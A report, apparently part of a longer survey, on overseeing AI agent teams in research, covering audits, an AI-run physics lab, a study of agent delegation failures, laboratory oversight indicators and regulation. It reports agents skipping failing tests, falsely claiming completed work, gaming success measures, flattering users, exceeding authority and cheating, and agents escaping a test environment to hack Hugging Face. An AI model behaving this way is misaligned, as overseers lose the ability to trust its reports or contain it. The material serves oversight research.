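| A different model | The April method tried on Sonnet 4 had no clear benefit | The reason for the failure |
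| Harmless requests | Models that scored well by refusing too much | Smaller losses of ability |
| A monitor that reads code | Methods that openly broke the rules | Repeated runs of approved code |
| A monitor that reads transcripts | Lucky reruns and disguised plans | Cheating that the agent doesn't write about |
| Human inspection | Unsuitable benchmarks, before the agents used them | Most of what happens in 1,601 transcripts |

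Independent tests also lose their value once agents optimise for them. In the August study's main experiments, the researchers used Petri only after selecting a method. In a later experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, with that model's Petri score as the target. The best attempt closed 65% of the gap, nearly as much as the released Opus 4.8, which closed 72%. This is more encouraging than April's failed production test, but it doesn't show how the model would do on an audit that Sonnet 5 hadn't optimised for.

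### From the Virtual Lab to expert checks

Manager agents have also led research in other sciences. The best-known early example is the Virtual Lab, which researchers at Stanford University and Biohub used to design nanobodies, small antibody fragments, against new variants of the virus that causes COVID-19. According to Stanford University (2025), a person set the problem, and an AI principal investigator chose the other agents it needed, such as an immunologist and a computational biologist. *The Virtual Lab* describes how the agents discussed the plan in team meetings and worked on specific tasks in individual meetings. One agent acted as a critic, and a human researcher gave high-level feedback.

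The team designed 92 nanobodies. Biohub's *With no need for sleep or food* reports that two showed particular promise in laboratory tests. Most candidates in this kind of search fail, so two out of 92 doesn't measure how often the agents were wrong. The laboratory tests mattered because they could reject a bad design however convincing the agents' discussion had been.

Later systems kept this structure. In Zhang, Eckmann and colleagues' *The Virtual Biotech*, a chief scientific officer agent passes questions about drug development to specialist agents and combines their answers. According to *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026), Google's Co-Scientist has a supervisor agent that manages other agents as they generate, criticise and rank hypotheses. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that human experts still chose which of Co-Scientist's leukaemia drug ideas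 to test in the laboratory.

Experts can also check a system's analysis. Clinical Laboratory International reports that Robin, another multi-agent system, analysed laboratory data and that human analysts confirmed its conclusions from the same raw data. This is a stronger check than reading Robin's report, but it can't reveal faults in how the data were collected.

*Into the Unknown* (2026) reports much worse results from nine AI agents that each tried 15 open research problems without a manager. Only 21 of the 135 submissions passed every integrity check, and none met the standard that scientists in each field had set. In 90 submissions the paper didn't match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and in 68 the agent falsely claimed that work was complete.

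Under the strict grading, a single failed item failed the whole submission. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, passed the integrity checks on 11 of 15 problems, while six of the nine agents never passed. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cautions that evidence about the honesty of AI research reports comes almost entirely from expert review or a single AI judge. Researchers have rarely compared such verdicts with those of people who checked each claim without knowing the judge's answer.

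*Kosmos* (2025) came closer to that standard by asking expert scientists to mark individual statements from an AI system as supported or refuted. When a statement was too unclear to judge, the researchers clarified it and asked again. That is reasonable for measuring accuracy, but a reader of the original report would have only the unclear version.

### An AI laboratory that rejected its own result

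A manager-led team can also catch a mistake that its main accuracy test misses. In *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins*, Mansouri, Kimura and colleagues (2026) let AI agents choose and carry out a physics project. Two agents shared the usual manager's job. A principal investigator agent selected the question and judged the results, while an agent called the manager passed documents between the agents and helped plan the experiment. Human researchers built the apparatus and set limits on things such as voltage and power.

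The principal investigator rejected 75 proposals over about 30 hours. The agents making proposals couldn't see each other's work and kept returning to the same ideas, which accounted for 52 of 56 early proposals. The manager listed these ideas and told later agents to avoid them, and the next nine proposals covered seven new directions.

The chosen question concerned tiny magnetic spins in a diamond, which respond slightly differently to the same microwave pulses. The agents wanted to know how many calibration measurements they needed to predict the average response to any sequence of up to *L* pulses. The original proposal showed that 8*L*² + 6*L* + 1 were enough. The principal investigator proved that the exact minimum is

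*L*² + 1

For three pulses, this reduces the number from 91 to 10.

To test the theory, the agents planned to hold back four measurements and use it to predict them. The principal investigator rejected the first design because ordinary interpolation could also have predicted these measurements, so a correct prediction would have been weak evidence for the theory. In the revised design, the theory and interpolation gave different predictions.

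The first full run met all ten accuracy criteria, but two control measurements failed, so the principal investigator ruled the run inconclusive. The signal had drifted upwards by 7.6% over the morning and jumped by another 2.9% when somebody switched on the room lights. The agents changed how they collected the data, kept the original criteria and reran the experiment for six hours. This time the controls passed. The measured contrast between the four responses was 40.0 ± 0.4, compared with a prediction of 39.7 ± 1.3 and an interpolation prediction of zero.

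This is one successful project, so it doesn't show how often such a team would reject a misleading result. But its procedure is a good model for other teams. The principal investigator had fixed the criteria and controls in advance, so it had to check the controls even though the accuracy results looked good. The main agents also ran on several models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which may have reduced their shared blind spots.

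The weak point was access to the data. The raw photon counts stayed on the instrument's computer, and the principal investigator judged the experiment from another agent's reports. The final AI reviewers saw only the manuscript. One of the human researchers also analysed the data, but Mansouri and colleagues don't report that an outside group repeated the experiment.

An auditor would also want to check when the agents made their predictions. In the final run, the agents locked their predictions after collecting the data but before calculating the four held-back results, and recorded a hash. The auditor could use the hash to detect later changes, but not to find out whether the experimentalist agent had looked at the answers first. That would require a log of the files the agent opened and the commands it ran on the instrument's computer.

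## Surveys, laboratory indicators and rules for delegation

In each of the research runs described above, the organisation that ran the agents also decided which records to keep and what to publish. Several proposals would take some of those decisions away from the organisation. Most of these proposals are untested, and the logging duties in the EU's AI Act probably don't apply to most research teams.

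### Finished tasks that still went wrong

One programmer asked an agent to make some failing tests pass, and the agent marked the tests to be skipped. No test failed any more, but the programmer had wanted working code. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) call this a delegation failure, meaning that an agent doesn't do the task the way the user expected. They don't count cases where the agent lacked the ability.

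An agent can deliver what the user literally asked for and still violate the user's expectations, because a short request leaves most of the method open. The agent interprets the request, chooses the steps and decides what to report, and it can go wrong at any of these points. Mittal and colleagues cite a study in which users regretted delegating after an agent exceeded its authority, even when they rated the result a success.

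Researchers collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit forums about AI agents, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They used these posts to develop a list of 23 kinds of failure in seven groups. An AI classifier then found 6,623 reported failures in 4,367 of the posts.

| Group | Share of reported failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wasted resources or stopping early | 29.0% | An agent keeps running without making progress |
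| Departing from instructions or a plan | 26.8% | The user approves a plan and the agent does something else |
| False accounts of the work | 17.3% | An agent reports updating a file that it left unchanged |
| Misjudged authority | 15.7% | An agent rewrites a text it was only asked to advise on |
| Overconfidence and flattery | 6.8% | An agent gives in to the user against the evidence |
| Exposed information | 2.5% | An agent gives out customers' names |
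| Gaming the measure of success | 1.9% | An agent closes support requests before anyone fixes the problem |

These shares don't measure how often agents fail. Nobody knows how many tasks the users delegated without posting about them, and people tend to post about what surprised or annoyed them. Many of the posts were about coding. The classifier also missed about a third of the failures that human readers marked in a test sample. It probably misses a larger share overall, because it had already flagged most of the posts in that sample.

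To estimate how common each kind of failure is, the researchers surveyed 73 experienced users. Each read short scenarios for five of the 23 kinds and said whether they had experienced something similar. The survey ranking had almost no correlation (0.03) with the Reddit ranking. For example, 15 of 17 people had seen an agent give in to the user against the evidence, but this made up only 1.4% of the Reddit reports. Unprompted memory was also a poor guide, since only 36 of the 73 participants described a specific delegation failure before they saw the scenarios. The survey's estimates are rough because only 14 to 17 people were asked about each kind.

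Neither method can count failures that nobody noticed. Participants rated the more serious kinds of failure as harder to notice (a correlation of −0.61), so the most serious failures may be missing most often from both sets of data. This matters especially for teams of agents. Just 42 of the forum reports fall under one of the 23 kinds, in which an agent starts unnecessary workers or gives them too many permissions. This kind of failure may be rare, or users may seldom see what one agent hands to another.

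### What laboratories could measure

A laboratory could get better figures than a forum because it has the agents' logs. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (March 2026), Chan, Padarath and colleagues proposed 14 indicators for companies that use AI to develop AI. They wanted to track the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets.

Automation could widen or narrow this gap. Agents leave more detailed records than people do, and a company can monitor them continuously in a way that employees wouldn't accept. But agents also produce more work to review. If automation leads a company to employ fewer researchers, those who remain may lose the hands-on knowledge they need to spot errors.

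The table gives Chan and colleagues' view of how sensitive it would be for a company to share each indicator.

| Indicator | Sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 1. AI performance on research tasks | Low |
| 2. Trials comparing AI, people and mixed teams | Low to moderate |
| 3. Share of deliberate test sabotage that oversight catches | Low to moderate |
| 4. Tests for misaligned behaviour, such as reward hacking | Low to moderate |
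| 5. Yearly fall in the computing needed for a given score | Low to moderate |
| 6. Staff surveys on AI use and productivity | Low |
| 7. AI's part in high-stakes decisions | High |
| 8. How researchers spend their time | Low to moderate |
| 9. Defects in AI-made work, by level of oversight | Moderate to high |
| 10. Real attempts by AI to subvert research | Moderate to high |
| 11. Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Moderate to high |
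| 12. How the company divides its computing | High |
| 13. Computing as a share of research spending | Moderate |
| 14. What agents may do without human approval | Moderate to high |

The ninth indicator is the most useful for an overseer, because it would show how often AI-made errors escape human review. A company would randomly sample code changes, data analyses and logs of how agents monitored training runs. For each item, it would record who or what reviewed it, any defects, how serious they were, and whether they were found during the review, afterwards or once the work was in use. Chan and colleagues consider this one of the hardest indicators to collect. People may disagree about what counts as a defect in a scientific paper, and much of the work is done partly by humans and partly by AI.

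The figure could also overstate the share of defects that reviewers catch. Suppose they find 40 defects and another 10 are discovered after approval, so they seem to have caught 80%. If 30 more are never discovered, they caught only half. Planting known errors would help correct for this. Comparing levels of review is also difficult, because a sensible company sends its riskiest work to its most careful reviewers. That work could have more defects than the rest even if the review is very effective.

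Laboratories commonly publish the first and fourth indicators. Anthropic has published part of the sixth, in a staff survey that asked whether Claude Opus 4.5 could completely automate a junior researcher. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* added internal data on how AI is speeding up its work, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that the company has promised more. Anthropic's studies also give partial figures for the third indicator (the share of dangerous commands that testers and a monitor caught) and the tenth (39 cheating attempts in 1,601 transcripts). But these figures cover one product test and one research project, not the company's research as a whole.

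No laboratory appears to publish the ninth indicator regularly. Chan and colleagues found little data of this kind in March, and the figures laboratories have released since mostly cover speed and ability. The indicators they publish most readily are also among the least sensitive, so voluntary publication is unlikely to fill the gap. Chan and colleagues suggest that laboratories report some of the other indicators to governments confidentially, and that outside organisations check the laboratories' figures.

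The fourteenth would be much easier to collect, since a company that uses agents must already decide what they can do without approval. But a written list can differ from practice. If people approve nearly every request, as Claude Code users do, "requires human approval" may mean little.

### Who answers for a worker's mistake

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev et al., 2026) proposes rules for chains in which agents delegate to other agents. Before delegating, an agent should divide the task until every part is small and definite enough to verify with the available methods. Responsibility for checking then passes up the chain. If a person A delegates to a manager B, and B delegates to a worker C, B must verify C's work and obtain proof. B then gives A the finished product and the full chain of attestations, in which each agent vouches for what it checked.

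B is accountable for everything A assigned to it, and can't excuse a failure by blaming C. In the earlier example of the inflated accuracy figure, the manager would be accountable for both its instruction to worker 14 and the result. Sun's formula, by contrast, can assign most of the responsibility to the last agent in the chain.

The rule gives the operator of a manager agent a reason to make the agent check its workers, but even a full set of attestations can't reveal a shared blind spot or a flaw in the plan. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that verification can fail. For some tasks they suggest cryptographic proofs, which can show that a computation ran correctly but not that it was the right one to run.

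Some research tasks, such as deciding which of two explanations is more plausible, have no reliable check. The rule, applied strictly, would keep a manager from delegating these tasks, so they are natural places for a human checkpoint.

Accountability also has to rest with someone who can bear the consequences. Tomašev and colleagues describe agents that hire each other under contracts, with software holding the payment until the work passes. A worker agent inside a laboratory has no money to lose, so the person or organisation running the team would have to answer for its work. The proposal is still largely conceptual, and *AESP* (2026), which tries to build a payment system along these lines, notes that it left the implementation open.

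### A limit on the number of agents

In *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, Davenport (2026) argues that governments should outlaw large swarms of agents and that a person can keep track of only a small group, "perhaps fewer than ten". Above that number, no person or group of people could follow everything the agents do, and the potential for harm seems to grow.

Davenport's main example is OpenAI's test of about 1,200 agents earlier in 2026. The agents were supposed to work separately but exchanged 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 later broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Davenport also cites the Navier–Stokes run and the dispute that followed it.

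One reply is that agents can monitor other agents. Davenport attributes this view to a Google DeepMind paper, but adds that its authors admit nobody has yet worked out how to do this. The experiments on shared blind spots also give reason for caution.

The number of agents is a poor measure of how hard they are to oversee. Lean could check the Navier–Stokes proof however many agents had worked on it, whereas a single agent can produce a flawed analysis that its user accepts. Ten agents are also too many for a person to follow everything they do, since even one can write faster than a person reads. The programming experiments on ethics also showed that small teams aren't reliably safe.

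A ban would also be hard to define. A company could run 100 teams of nine, or use nine agents for much longer. OpenAI's agents weren't meant to be a team, so a rule against teams might not have covered the test. Better isolation would have addressed the problem more directly.

Davenport's argument is strongest where nobody can check the result or be confident of containing the agents. A limit would at least reduce the damage there, because 700 agents can attack more targets than seven. Tying the limit to what the operator can verify and contain would make more sense than setting it at ten for every project.

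### Evaluators inside laboratories and a waiting period

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed rules for laboratories rather than for teams of agents. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside laboratories, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and limits on the pace of progress at the frontier. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Government or licensed testers could block internal training as well as releases.

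The evaluators, modeled on bank supervisors, would be outsiders with the same kind of access as employees. Amodei first proposed them in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes Amodei's admission there that, although Anthropic's safety reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Anthropic says it has since begun working with such evaluators.

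For agent teams, this could be the most useful of the five. An evaluator with real access could draw a random sample of transcripts, compare them with the manager's reports, and check figures such as the ninth indicator. But evaluators who spend years inside one company could come to side with it, as Tirole's supervisors did with their workers, so the rules should provide for rotation and for pay that the company doesn't control.

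The speed limit would stop a company from using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models for an initial 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. During the wait, the new model couldn't manage a team of agents working on its successor's abilities. Anthropic has adopted an experimental 14-day version that still allows the model to do safety and security research.

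To apply that exception, someone has to decide which research counts as safety research. The weak-to-strong project had a safety purpose, but a method that gets better performance from a strong model trained on poor labels could also make models more capable. An evaluator would need to see the assignments and the code, since a project's title is easy to change.

Critics mostly object that the wait is too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of models would bring AI beyond human control. Six waits of 14 days would delay that point by 84 days. By the same calculation, waits of 60 to 90 days would delay it by 12 to 18 months. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls the plan a step in the right direction but believes that making the risk very small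 would take many years of slowdown. Lifland argues that such a long slowdown would probably require an agreement with China, because the US lead is much shorter. Lifland also favours pausing AI research as soon as possible. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

The value of a short wait depends on what people do with it. A fourteen-day wait has ten working days, in which four people each reading one transcript an hour could get through 320. That is enough for a 95% chance of including at least one transcript with a fault that affects 1% of them. The readers would need transcripts from realistic test runs of the new model, and would have to recognise the fault when they saw it. Fourteen days could therefore be enough to find a common problem, but probably not to fix it and test the fix.

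Another objection, raised by Karpf (2026) in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to the September essay, questions whether the industry should police itself and points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. This objection applies more to Anthropic's voluntary steps than to the November plan, under which outsiders could block a company's training runs. But the plan has so far had a chilly reception outside Anthropic, as Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*.

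### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act already has rules on logging and human oversight, but they cover "high-risk" systems, which are mainly safety components of regulated products and systems for listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring, education and law enforcement. These systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and the companies that supply and use them must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when something goes wrong, override its output and stop it. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

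These duties would suit a manager-led team well, but scientific research isn't one of the listed uses. A team that screened job applicants could be covered, while one that ran machine-learning experiments normally wouldn't be. The duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so an organisation should check the current text.

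Separate rules cover general-purpose models, including those that most agents run on. Developers of the most powerful models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, keep them secure and report serious incidents. These rules took effect on 2 August 2025 (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The rules don't require a company to log every assignment from a manager agent to a worker agent.

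The Act also exempts systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research, as well as research, testing and development before a product goes on the market or into use. The second exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions.

A laboratory that uses an unreleased model to manage experiments on its successor could therefore argue that the Act doesn't apply. The argument is weaker for a team of agents that runs on a model the company already sells, because the duties for that model continue. The Act also requires developers of the most powerful models to assess risks from development, which is hard to reconcile with a complete exemption for work inside the laboratory.

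Two incidents from the summer may settle part of this. OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. An escape affects the real world, but the companies hadn't planned a real-world test. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such cases.

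Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the AI Office had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic. The requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor use of their models, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient.

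Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies on 6 December. Faisal, citing a Bloomberg report, writes that formal proceedings could open in December but the decision may be delayed until January. A company that broke the rules could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

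California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act deals with internal use more directly. As Chan and colleagues explain, it requires large frontier developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. An agent team inside a laboratory could fall within that description. But a duty to describe an approach is much weaker than a duty to keep particular logs or have a person approve particular actions.
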